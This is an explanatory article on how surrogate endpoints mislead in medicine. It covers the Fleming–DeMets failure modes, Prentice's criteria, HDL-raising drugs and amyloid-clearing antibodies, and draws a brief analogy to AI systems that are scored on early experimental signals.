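# How surrogate endpoints mislead: four causal failures in medicine and in AI systems that propose hypotheses

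## What a surrogate endpoint is and the four ways it can fail

A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to obtain. The term comes from clinical trials, where a blood test, a scan or a blood pressure reading may stand in for survival. Regulators have approved many drugs on such evidence. Some of those drugs did not help patients, and a few raised the death rate. The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described four causal reasons for such failures in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Their reasoning is also relevant to AI systems that propose scientific hypotheses, because developers often reward those systems for early laboratory or computer results, long before anyone knows whether the hypotheses are true.

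### Blood pressure in place of strokes

Most people with high blood pressure feel well. Doctors treat it because over the years it leads to strokes and heart attacks. Avoiding those is the final outcome, the result the work is meant to achieve, and the blood pressure reading is the surrogate. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) defines the final outcome in medicine's usual terms, as how a patient feels, functions or survives.

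A treatment effect is the average difference an intervention makes compared with not having it. The best way to estimate it is a randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups start out alike on average. A causal pathway is a chain of causes that leads from a disease or an intervention to an outcome. For example, stiff arteries raise blood pressure, the pressure weakens a vessel in the brain, and the vessel bursts. A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. Age is a confounder of grey hair and stroke. Grey-haired people have more strokes because they are older on average, so dyeing their hair would not lower their risk.

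Counting strokes directly takes thousands of people and years of waiting, because few participants will have one during the trial, whereas a pill that works lowers blood pressure within weeks. Final outcomes also reflect many influences besides the treatment, which dilutes the treatment effect and increases the number of patients a trial needs (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, 2020). In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (2013), Ciani, Buyse and colleagues compared trials from six leading medical journals. Trials with a surrogate as their primary outcome, the measurement on which a trial's main conclusion rests, had a median of 371 participants, compared with 741 for trials with a final outcome. In chronic conditions, the median follow-up was 255 days for surrogate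 trials and 730 days for final-outcome trials.

Even a sound surrogate has a drawback. Fleming and Powers point out that the smaller, shorter trials it allows yield less information about safety, so harms are more often discovered after the drug is on sale.

Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate, but it predicts some outcomes better than others. In 2005 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered randomised trials with about 500,000 patients, in which larger falls in blood pressure were associated with larger reductions in strokes, heart attacks and similar events. The analysts examined each drug class separately because each might have its own side effects. According to Fleming and Powers, effects on blood pressure predicted effects on stroke very well, effects on heart attacks and deaths less well, and effects on heart failure poorly. The FDA's *Table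 of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists blood pressure in hypertension as "mechanism agnostic", meaning that its use is not tied to one way of lowering blood pressure. Most entries in the table name a particular kind of drug, and the FDA decides case by case whether a surrogate is acceptable.

Few surrogates have this much support. One research group looked for meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many trials) linking surrogates to final outcomes in more than three dozen chronic diseases other than cancer. It found none for 59% of the surrogates, according to the medical news site MDedge.

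### Why a correlation is not enough

Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood whose level tends to rise with prostate cancer. A high level gives a doctor reason to look for a tumour, and a rising level in a man already under treatment suggests a worse outlook. Using PSA for diagnosis or prognosis requires only that it be correlated with the course of the disease, whatever the reason for the correlation. Statisticians call this an individual-level association, meaning that differences in the surrogate between patients predict differences in their final outcomes.

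Judging a drug is different, because the drug may change the reading without changing whatever made the reading informative. In prostate cancer, the mass of tumour both causes death and raises PSA. A drug that only cleared PSA from the blood would improve every patient's reading without preventing any deaths.

The mistake is harder to spot when the measurement looks like the disease itself. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not. Fleming and Powers point out that patients with stronger immune systems may both respond to the drug and live longer, even if the drug does not help them. Immune strength would then be a confounder, and the correlation would look the same. The correlation therefore does not show, as many oncologists believed, that a drug which shrinks more tumours will lengthen more lives. Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a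 correlate does not a surrogate make", and both have gone on repeating the line.

### The four failures

Fleming and DeMets drew their argument as arrow diagrams, which DeMets reproduces in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*. In the favourable case, the diagram shows a single chain, disease → surrogate → final outcome, and the intervention acts on the link between the disease and the surrogate. The treatment can therefore affect the final outcome only through the surrogate, which investigators measure.

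In Failure A, the surrogate is not on the causal pathway from the disease to the final outcome. The disease causes both separately, so they correlate even though the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. An intervention that changes only the surrogate gives a false positive, because the reading improves without any benefit, as it would with the imaginary PSA-clearing drug.

In failure B, the surrogate lies on a pathway to the outcome, but the disease acts through several pathways and the intervention changes only the one the surrogate measures. The others continue to cause harm. The surrogate is accurate for its own pathway, so the error comes from treating it as a measure of the whole disease. This produces a false positive or, at best, an overestimate of the benefit to patients.

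In failure C, an intervention helps patients but the surrogate reading doesn't change. The intervention may act on the disease through a pathway that the surrogate doesn't measure, or it may act through the surrogate's own pathway with an effect too small for the test to detect. This is a false negative, and a developer who trusted the surrogate would abandon a useful drug.

In failure D, the intervention affects the final outcome by a route unrelated to the disease process. This effect may be beneficial, but it can also be an off-target harm. A drug may improve the surrogate, and even produce the benefit expected from that improvement, while injuring the patient in a way the surrogate can't reveal, so the harm is missed. Fleming and Powers give more examples of this failure than of any other.

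The arrows don't show how large a change in the surrogate the patient needs, or how soon, and a surrogate can be on the right pathway while nobody knows either. Fleming and Powers describe a comparison of reteplase and alteplase, two drugs that dissolve the clot in a heart attack. The surrogate was the share of patients with good blood flow in the blocked artery. Reteplase was ahead at 60 minutes (51% against 37%) and at 90 minutes (60% against 45%). But it showed no survival advantage in a trial of 15,000 patients, where 7.43% of those on reteplase died within 30 days, against 7.22% on alteplase. When investigators went back to the earlier trial, they found that reteplase had been behind at 30 minutes (27% against 39%). This early lag is a plausible explanation because heart muscle dies quickly, but investigators found it only after they knew the mortality results.

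### Prentice's two conditions

Seven years before the four diagrams, the statistician Ross Prentice, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), had proposed a strict definition. A measurement deserves the name of surrogate only if a test for any treatment effect on it is also a valid test for a treatment effect on the final outcome. He then looked for conditions that would make this true. Write T for the final outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment a patient receives. In the short notation that DeMets uses, the conditions are

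$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$$

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

The upper line is the correlation condition, which requires that knowing the surrogate changes the prediction of the outcome. The lower line is much harder to meet, because it requires that once the surrogate is known, knowing the patient's treatment adds nothing to the prediction. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Prentice's own version uses rates over time, so at every moment of follow-up, patients with the same surrogate history must have the same death rate whichever treatment they received.

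A line of probability shows why full capture matters. The chance of the outcome under a given treatment is an average over the possible readings s of the surrogate:

$$P(T \mid Z) = \sum_s P(T \mid S=s, Z)\, P(S=s \mid Z)$$

If the surrogate fully captures the treatment's effect on the outcome, the first factor does not depend on Z. The treatment can then affect the outcome only by changing patients' surrogate readings, so a treatment that changes no patient's reading has no effect on the outcome.

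In an invented example, 60% of untreated patients have high blood pressure and a 10% risk of stroke, and the other 40% have normal pressure and a 4% risk. The overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4% = 7.6%. A drug cuts the share with high pressure to 20%. If the drug affects stroke risk only through blood pressure, the overall risk falls to 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. But if it also promotes clotting and adds three percentage points to everyone's risk, the overall risk is 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 7% = 8.2%, higher than without the drug. Patients with normal pressure still have a lower risk than patients with high pressure, with or without the drug, so the correlation condition holds. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

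The invented drug is a case of failure D, but the other failures also violate full capture, because treated and untreated patients with the same reading have different prognoses. When a drug clears PSA without affecting the tumour (failure A), a treated man with a low reading has more cancer than an untreated man with the same reading. When a drug corrects only one of several pathways (failure B), a treated patient with a normal reading may still have severe disease elsewhere, whereas an untreated patient with that reading probably has mild disease overall. When a drug helps by an unmeasured route (failure C), treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same readings.

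Whether a measurement is a surrogate therefore depends on which interventions are being compared. Prentice gives the example of smoking histories, which might be useful for comparing two educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer but would be useless for comparing two drugs meant to prevent it.

Full capture has limits as a working test. It justifies inferring "no effect on the outcome" from "no effect on the surrogate", but developers usually want to infer a benefit from a good surrogate result, which requires more than full capture. Prentice had to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out in their effect on average risk. Berger, in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* (2004), objected to the popular belief that meeting the criterion is enough to infer a benefit from a surrogate result. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions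 are hard to verify and match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints have two values, such as alive or dead.

No single set of data can rule out that a surrogate predicted the outcome by luck. In a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), Fleming noted that a trial shows only the net effect of a treatment. An unmeasured benefit and an unmeasured harm may offset each other, so that the outcome still matches the surrogate's prediction. He concluded that evaluating a surrogate requires both knowledge of the biology and pooled results from many trials, which show whether effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across interventions (trial-level surrogacy).

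### How common surrogates are, and how much larger their effects look

The share of trials that use a surrogate as their primary outcome varies with the field and with how reviewers define a surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues give a range of 17% to 78% in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (2024). Even among trials published in 2005 and 2006, one review found 17% (107 of 626) and Ciani and colleagues found 27% (137 of 511). Only a third of the 107 reports in the first review discussed whether the surrogate had been validated (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, 2022).

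The share is higher among trials that support new drugs. Of the 75 pivotal trials behind the FDA's novel drug approvals in 2020, 34 (45%) had a surrogate as primary endpoint, according to CenterWatch's *Surrogate Endpoints, Fewer Trials Continue to Back Novel Drug Approvals*. US law also provides a faster route, accelerated approval, for which a surrogate need only be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025) counts 333 such approvals granted by June 30, 2025.

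The best-known estimate of how much surrogates overstate benefit comes from Ciani and colleagues, who compared 51 trials with surrogate outcomes and 83 with final outcomes. They expressed each treatment effect as an odds ratio, the odds of a bad result with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower ratio means a greater benefit. The pooled odds ratio was 0.51 for the surrogate trials and 0.76 for the others. After adjustment for differences such as clinical area, sample size and length of follow-up, the two groups' odds ratios differed by a factor of 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04), so treatment effects looked nearly 50% larger in the surrogate trials.

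The ratio of 1.46 fell to 1.28 when the team also adjusted for whether a trial ran at a single hospital, which surrogate trials did more often. The interval around the lower figure (0.96 to 1.72) includes no difference. The team also compared different trials of different treatments, rather than following each drug from its surrogate result to its final outcome. Even without any of the four failures, a drug may well affect a laboratory value more than the death rate, because many other things affect who dies. The 1.46 is therefore a fair reason not to treat a surrogate effect as the patient's benefit, but it doesn't measure how often surrogates point in the wrong direction.

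### The same substitution in AI systems

A hypothesis generator is an AI system that proposes hypotheses for testing, such as research ideas or candidate molecules. The final outcome is whether the hypothesis holds, or whether the method works where people will use it, and finding out can take months of computing or years in the clinic. Developers who want to train or steer such a system cannot wait that long for each proposal, so they score it on an intermediate signal, an early and inexpensive experimental result. This might be how a small model performs after a short training run, or how tightly a computer program predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein. The signal corresponds to the surrogate, and each proposal corresponds to the treatment. A signal that ranked earlier proposals correctly meets the correlation condition, as PSA does. The next proposal that raises the signal may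 or may not do better in the final test, depending on how it raises the signal. A new kind of proposal, like a new class of drug, may do so by a different route than earlier ones did.

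## HDL cholesterol: a marker that predicts heart disease but is not its cause

HDL cholesterol is a good example of failure A because researchers have tested whether it affects heart disease, using both genetics and large drug trials.

Cholesterol doesn't dissolve in blood, so it travels inside particles of fat and protein. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol into artery walls, where it collects in plaques that can rupture and cause a heart attack. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles take up cholesterol from cells, including the immune cells inside plaques, and help return it to the liver for excretion in bile. The usual blood test measures how much cholesterol the HDL particles contain when the blood is drawn. Because HDL particles remove cholesterol from plaques, a higher reading seemed to mean cleaner arteries, and HDL became known as "good cholesterol". Several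 drug companies spent years trying to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL cholesterol.

### How strongly HDL predicts heart disease

Researchers first reported in the 1960s and 1970s that people with more HDL cholesterol had less heart disease. Hassan and Philip (2016), in *CANHEART*, review later studies in which each additional milligram per decilitre (mg/dL) of HDL cholesterol went with a 2–3% lower risk of coronary heart disease. If those percentages compound, a person with 60 mg/dL has between a third and nearly a half less risk than a person with 40 mg/dL. The link remained after adjustment for other risk factors in a German study of 19,698 volunteers. In a trial of 9,770 heart patients on statins (the standard LDL-lowering drugs), HDL cholesterol still predicted who would have further trouble. If a surrogate only had to correlate with the outcome, HDL cholesterol would be an excellent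 one.

Statistical adjustment accounts only for the confounders that researchers have measured, and the CANHEART study suggests that some remained. It followed 631,762 adults in Ontario without earlier cardiovascular disease for about five years. After adjustment, men with HDL of 30 mg/dL or less had an 81% higher rate of cardiovascular death than men with 41–50 mg/dL. They also had a 61% higher rate of death from cancer and twice the rate of death from all remaining causes. The differences were larger in women. Clearing cholesterol from arteries is unlikely to prevent cancer, so Hassan and Philip conclude that low HDL is probably a marker of risk rather than a specific cause of heart disease. People with low HDL also had lower incomes, less healthy habits and higher triglycerides (another blood fat). However, an older analysis of four American studies found HDL essentially unrelated to non-cardiovascular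 deaths.

Triglycerides are a likely confounder. Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP), a protein in the blood, moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and triglyceride-rich particles, and moves triglyceride the other way. When triglyceride-rich particles are plentiful, HDL loses more cholesterol. These particles can also deposit cholesterol in artery walls. A person with many of them would therefore have both low HDL cholesterol and more plaque, even if HDL cholesterol itself had no effect on the arteries.

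### Genes as a natural trial

Observational studies can't fully separate the effect of HDL from the effects of the habits and illnesses that accompany it. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited differences to avoid this problem.

A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and chance determines which. Suppose one variant of the gene raises HDL and does nothing else that affects the heart. Among children of the same parents, those who inherit the variant will have higher HDL for life, but on average they will be no richer, no thinner and no less likely to smoke than those who don't. Chance has in effect assigned them to higher HDL, much as a randomised trial assigns patients to a drug. Researchers then compare how many carriers and non-carriers have heart attacks. Most studies use unrelated people instead of siblings, so researchers also have to check that carriers and non-carriers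 don't differ in ancestry.

The size of the expected difference follows from a short calculation. Let d be the amount by which the variant raises HDL, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's levels vary). Let OR<sub>HDL</sub> be the factor by which one additional standard deviation of HDL multiplies the odds of a heart attack. Then the odds ratio for carriers compared with non-carriers should satisfy

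$$\log \mathrm{OR}_{\text{carriers}} = d \times \log \mathrm{OR}_{\text{HDL}}$$

If HDL has no effect, OR<sub>HDL</sub> is 1, its logarithm is zero, and carriers have the same risk as non-carriers, however much the variant raises their HDL. The calculation fails if the variant affects the heart other than through HDL, which is a genetic case of failure D. Researchers therefore look for variants that leave the other known risk factors unchanged.

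In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues published the best-known test of whether HDL protects the heart (figures here are as reported by Hassan and Philip). They studied a variant of *LIPG*, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down HDL. Carriers have higher HDL but similar levels of other risk factors. If HDL protected the heart as strongly as the observational studies implied, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk of heart attack (odds ratio 0.87). The team compared 20,913 people who had had a heart attack with 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11).

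A single variant might have an unnoticed harmful effect that cancels a real benefit, so Voight's team also combined 14 common variants that affect HDL into a genetic score. They built a similar score for LDL to check that the method could detect a real cause.

| One standard deviation higher | Odds ratio for heart attack, from observation | Odds ratio, from the genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58–0.66) | 0.93 (0.68–1.26) |
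| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45–1.63) | 2.13 (1.69–2.69) |

The LDL score confirmed LDL as a cause, and the genetic estimate of its effect was larger than the observational estimate, perhaps because genes raise LDL for life. For HDL, the genetic interval excludes the strong protection seen in observational studies, but it is wide enough to include a modest benefit. Later researchers have interpreted the genetic evidence differently. Lan and Watts (2025), in *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, cite two more recent studies that again found no causal link between HDL cholesterol and cardiovascular disease. Schmidt, Hunt and colleagues (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease*, call the results of such gene-wide searches inconclusive.

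Genetic evidence also can't establish what a drug will do in a patient who starts it at sixty. Genetic studies had long supported lipoprotein(a), another blood fat, as a cause of heart disease. But in November 2026 investigators reported that the drug pelacarsen had lowered it by 78% in more than 8,300 patients with cardiovascular disease without reducing heart attacks, strokes and related events (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026). Kausik Ray, a professor at Imperial College London who has led several trials of lipid drugs, still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause, but thinks treatment may have to start earlier, last longer or go to patients with higher levels or poorly controlled risk factors (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). For HDL, too, only drug trials could settle whether raising it helps patients.

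### Drugs that raised HDL

Niacin, a B vitamin, raises HDL at high doses. In the AIM-HIGH trial, 3,414 patients with cardiovascular disease and low HDL who were already taking statins received either niacin or a placebo. Median HDL in the niacin group rose from 35 to 42 mg/dL. The sponsors stopped the trial after following patients for an average of three years because niacin wasn't helping. In the niacin group, 16.4% of patients had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16.2% in the placebo group.

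AIM-HIGH was small enough to miss a modest benefit, but HPS2-THRIVE, with 25,673 patients, was much less likely to miss one. It combined niacin with laropiprant, a drug that reduces the flushing niacin causes. Patients on niacin had HDL 6 mg/dL higher and LDL 10 mg/dL lower than those on placebo, and the LDL reduction alone should have given them some benefit. Major vascular events occurred in 13.2% of the niacin group and 13.7% of the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Niacin also increased the rate of serious side effects, including infections, bleeding and new diabetes.

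CETP inhibitors raise HDL much further by blocking the protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL. Most of them also lower LDL. Schmidt and colleagues pooled 15 trials of four such drugs, with 79,961 participants. The changes in HDL and LDL in the table below are their pooled estimates, and the other columns describe the largest trial of each drug.

| Drug and largest trial | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in LDL | Result compared with placebo |
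|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib (ILLUMINATE) | 15,067 | +52% | −20% | 25% higher rate of cardiovascular events and 58% higher death rate |
| Dalcetrapib (dal-OUTCOMES) | 15,871 | +29% | −1% | No benefit: 8.3% had an event, against 8.0% |
| Evacetrapib (ACCELERATE) | 12,092 | +132% | −37% | No benefit: 12.9% had an event, against 12.8% |
| Anacetrapib (REVEAL) | 30,449 | +130% | −38% | 9% lower rate of major coronary events: 10.8% against 11.8% |

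Dalcetrapib comes closest to testing HDL alone because it left LDL almost unchanged. Patients in its main trial began with an average HDL of about 42 mg/dL, so a 29% rise is about 12 mg/dL. If each additional mg/dL lowered risk by 2–3%, that rise should have prevented between a fifth and a third of coronary events. The trial's confidence interval (a hazard ratio of 0.93 to 1.16) is compatible with a reduction of at most 7%. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and prevented no more events, which weakens the argument that dalcetrapib raised HDL too little or too late.

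### Torcetrapib and the problem of two failures at once

Torcetrapib was the first of the four to reach a large outcome trial. Pfizer halted its development in 2006 because of excess deaths and cardiac events, according to European Biotechnology's *CHMP backs first CETP inhibitor after two decades of failure*. In the final count, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 on placebo. HDL rose, yet more patients died, which is an example of the surrogate paradox. Some heart-rhythm drugs had earlier produced a similar reversal.

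Systolic blood pressure also rose by about 5 mmHg in patients on torcetrapib. They had more sodium and less potassium in their blood, and more aldosterone, an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain sodium and excrete potassium. The retained sodium holds water in the circulation, which raises blood pressure. Patients whose potassium fell most had a higher risk of death.

Torcetrapib doesn't seem to raise blood pressure by blocking CETP. It also raised blood pressure in mice, which have no CETP of their own. Schmidt and colleagues found that people whose genes give them less CETP have blood pressure about 0.2 mmHg lower, so a drug that only blocked CETP shouldn't raise it. Torcetrapib apparently acts on the adrenal glands by a separate route, which makes the rise in blood pressure an off-target harm (failure D).

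Aldosterone may not account for all of the additional deaths. Some patients died of infections or cancer, which a modest rise in blood pressure wouldn't explain. The trial had only 152 deaths, so chance could have affected the pattern of causes. Hassan and Philip mention another possibility, that torcetrapib produced HDL particles that worked badly.

Torcetrapib did harm through an action unrelated to HDL (failure D), which made it hard to see that raising HDL brought no detectable benefit (failure A). Investigators who had only the torcetrapib trial could reasonably think that raising HDL had helped patients and that the drug's toxicity had hidden the benefit. If so, a less toxic CETP inhibitor would save lives, and other companies continued developing theirs. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib largely lacked torcetrapib's toxicity. In their trials, patients taking the drug did not die at a higher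 rate, but the expected benefit didn't appear either. Torcetrapib therefore illustrates both failures, though the evidence for failure A comes mostly from the trials of other drugs.

### Whether the function of HDL matters

A common reply is that these trials tested the wrong property of HDL. The blood test measures how much cholesterol the particles hold, which is a poor guide to how quickly they remove it from plaques. Lan and Watts raise the possibility that CETP inhibitors, which keep cholesterol inside HDL, might even slow its return to the liver.

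Some evidence supports the reply. Laboratories can measure cholesterol efflux capacity, the ability of a person's HDL to draw cholesterol out of immune cells. In a study of 2,924 adults in Dallas, HDL cholesterol didn't predict cardiovascular events after adjustment, but the quarter of participants with the highest efflux capacity had a 67% lower risk than the quarter with the lowest. Particle size may matter as well. Lan and Watts describe two Mendelian randomisation studies that linked larger HDL particles to higher cardiovascular risk and measures of medium-sized particles to lower risk. Niacin and CETP inhibitors can increase the number of large particles, so they may have raised total HDL cholesterol by adding the less useful kind.

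The AEGIS-II trial tested CSL112, a drug meant to improve HDL's function directly. CSL112 is an infusion of apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein in HDL, purified from human plasma. It roughly doubles the level of that protein and increases efflux capacity about fourfold. Investigators randomly assigned 18,219 patients who had just had a heart attack to four weekly infusions of CSL112 or placebo. Within 90 days, 4.8% of the CSL112 group and 5.2% of the placebo group had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.05), so the trial did not establish a benefit.

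Lan and Watts think the approach deserves further study. Four infusions may be too few to change plaques that took decades to form, more than 90% of patients were on statins, and the investigators didn't select patients whose HDL worked poorly. Among patients who began with LDL of at least 100 mg/dL, those on CSL112 had significantly fewer events. This result is a reason for another trial, and Lan and Watts propose one in people with inherited high cholesterol. But it is weak evidence that the drug works, because investigators who examine many subgroups after a disappointing main result will sometimes find a difference by chance.

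Even if HDL function protects arteries, HDL cholesterol remains a poor surrogate because drugs can raise it substantially without the expected benefit. Efflux capacity has not been shown to be a suitable replacement. It predicted events well in observational research, as HDL cholesterol had, but the largest trial of a drug that improved it found no clear benefit for patients.

### Anacetrapib, obicetrapib and the return to LDL

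Of the four CETP inhibitors, only anacetrapib reduced major coronary events, by 9% in the REVEAL trial. The drug lowered LDL as well as raising HDL, and the LDL reduction may be enough to explain the benefit, so the trial does not establish that raising HDL prevents coronary events.

The comparison requires an estimate of how much LDL reduction normally helps. In the interview with Campbell, Ray gives the usual rule that lowering LDL by 38 mg/dL reduces the risk of cardiovascular events by 22%. In REVEAL, cholesterol outside HDL particles, most of which is LDL, fell by about 17 mg/dL. The expected relative risk is then

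$$0.78^{17/38} \approx 0.89$$

or a reduction of roughly 10%, close to the 9% that the trial found. This leaves little for the doubling of HDL to explain.

Evacetrapib is harder to fit into this account, because it also lowered LDL but prevented no events. This may be partly because its trial was shorter. Median follow-up was only 26 months, compared with 49 months in REVEAL, where the benefit appeared only after the first two years. Standard LDL tests can also overstate how much CETP inhibitors lower LDL. Neither point fully explains the difference between the two drugs.

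Schmidt and colleagues dispute the conclusion that HDL plays no part. Using variants in and near the CETP gene, they found that people with less CETP had a slightly lower risk of coronary heart disease (odds ratio 0.95). When they used statistical models to divide this effect between HDL and LDL, they attributed it to HDL, with an odds ratio of 0.85 per standard deviation increase. On this view, the earlier drugs failed because of their own defects and CETP is still a good target. But the effect is hard to divide because variants in a single gene change several kinds of particle together, so some of the effect attributed to HDL may be due to another particle. When the team replaced LDL cholesterol with apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and similar particles, the results suggested that it too accounted for some of the effect, but the estimate was imprecise. It is easier to show from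 genetic data that less CETP is beneficial than to show which of its consequences produces the benefit.

Developers of the newest CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, now present it as an LDL-lowering drug. Menarini (2026), which holds the European rights, announced the European Commission's approval in September 2026, and the UK regulator approved the drug in November (MHRA, *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) gives the drug's benefit as lower LDL cholesterol, without mentioning HDL. High blood pressure is among the most common side effects, which deserves attention because torcetrapib raised blood pressure.

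The approval still rests on a surrogate, but LDL has much stronger support than HDL had. Ray notes that drugs acting through five different pathways have lowered LDL and reduced cardiovascular events. HDL never had this kind of evidence for trial-level surrogacy.

NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026), which develops obicetrapib, reports 23% fewer major cardiovascular events with the drug in a pooled analysis of two trials. It attributes 84.5% of that reduction to lower LDL and lipoprotein(a) together, with LDL contributing most. Both trials lasted a year and were mainly designed to measure LDL, so they can give only an early indication of the effect on heart attacks and deaths. PREVAIL, the trial meant to measure those outcomes, has more than 9,500 patients. The company planned an interim analysis for the last quarter of 2026 and expects the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial doesn't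 stop early for efficacy, it should finish by the end of 2027, according to Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026*. Because obicetrapib changes both HDL and LDL, even a clear benefit in PREVAIL would not by itself show that raising HDL had helped.

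## Amyloid plaque in Alzheimer's disease: clearing one contributor among several

Genetic studies strongly support amyloid, the protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as a cause of the disease, whereas they gave little support to HDL cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. Drugs can now clear most of a patient's plaque within about 18 months, yet patients who take them decline only somewhat more slowly than patients on placebo. Many researchers interpret this as failure B, in which a drug corrects one pathway while others keep doing damage. Other researchers think that treatment comes too late, or that plaque was the wrong target.

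### Plaque, brain scans and the genetic evidence

Enzymes in the brain cut amyloid beta from a larger protein called APP. The fragments stick together, first in small soluble clumps and later in the insoluble deposits known as plaques. Doctors once needed an autopsy to see plaques, but they can now use positron emission tomography (PET). A technician injects a slightly radioactive tracer that binds to plaque, and a scanner records where the tracer collects. Researchers report the result in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for healthy young adults and 100 is the average for people with typical Alzheimer's dementia. In the main trial of the drug donanemab, patients needed at least 37 centiloids to enter, and investigators counted anything below 24.1 as clearance (Zimmer, Sims and colleagues, 2025, *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease*).

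Mutations in APP, or in the enzyme that cuts it, change amyloid production and cause dementia in nearly everyone who inherits them, often before the age of 60. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the APP gene, and almost all have plaques by about 40. A rare variant found in Iceland reduces amyloid production and protects carriers against Alzheimer's disease. These genetic findings support the amyloid cascade hypothesis, which holds that amyloid accumulates first and sets off the rest of the disease. If so, plaque lies on the causal pathway and removing it should help.

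But these genes alter amyloid production from birth, and they affect the soluble clumps as well as the plaques. Studying them can't show which form does the harm, or whether removing plaque at 70 will help someone whose plaques began to form at 50.

Other processes also injure the brain. A protein called tau forms tangles inside nerve cells, and the spread of tangles matches patients' symptoms more closely than the amount of plaque does. Immune cells in the brain can cause lasting inflammation, and damaged blood vessels deprive tissue of oxygen. Pathologists find more than one kind of damage in most older people who die with dementia, and many older people with plaques have no symptoms. An accurate amyloid scan could therefore still be a poor predictor of how a treated patient will fare.

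### What a point on the clinical scale means

Most of the trials measured patients' decline with the Clinical Dementia Rating Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates impairment in six areas: memory, orientation, judgment, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* gives the ratings as 0 for none, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. The total ranges from 0 to 18, and higher scores mean greater impairment.

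Early in the disease, half a point is one step in one area, such as the change from slight but consistent forgetfulness to memory loss that interferes with daily life. A full point could mean a step like that in two areas, or a change from mild to moderate in one.

A drug's effect is a difference between group averages, which is harder to picture. In the main trial of lecanemab, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points in 18 months and patients on the drug by 1.21. The difference of 0.45 points is 2.5% of the whole scale, but 27% of the decline in the placebo group. It can also be expressed as time. If patients decline at a steady rate, the placebo group had worsened by 1.21 points after

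$$\frac{1.21}{1.66} \times 18 \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

so lecanemab delayed the decline by about five months. Makers usually quote the 27%, and critics usually quote the points.

In one much-cited estimate, the smallest worsening that clinicians consider meaningful is about 1 point in mild cognitive impairment (the stage before dementia) and 1.6 points in mild dementia. No antibody has produced a difference that large between the treated and placebo groups in a main trial. However, the estimate describes change in a single patient. Lecanemab would have had to prevent 60% of the decline for the group averages to differ by a full point after 18 months. A smaller effect could still grow to a point over several years if it lasts.

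### The main antibody trials

The drugs are antibodies, laboratory-made immune proteins that bind to amyloid and help the brain's immune cells remove it. All six trials in the table enrolled people with plaque and mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The last two columns compare the drug with placebo, and a negative CDR-SB figure means that people on the drug declined less.

| Drug and trial | Participants | Length | Plaque removed (centiloids) | CDR-SB difference (95% confidence interval) |
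|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, high dose (EMERGE) | 1,638 | 78 weeks | about 60 | −0.39 (−0.69 to −0.09) |
| Aducanumab, high dose (ENGAGE) | 1,647 | 78 weeks | about 55 | +0.03 (−0.26 to 0.33) |
| Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | 1,795 | 18 months | 59 | −0.45 (−0.67 to −0.23) |
| Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) | 1,736 | 76 weeks | 88 | −0.70 (−0.95 to −0.45) |
| Gantenerumab (GRADUATE I) | 985 | 116 weeks | 66 | −0.31 (−0.66 to 0.05) |
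| Gantenerumab (GRADUATE II) | 980 | 116 weeks | 56 | −0.19 (−0.55 to 0.17) |

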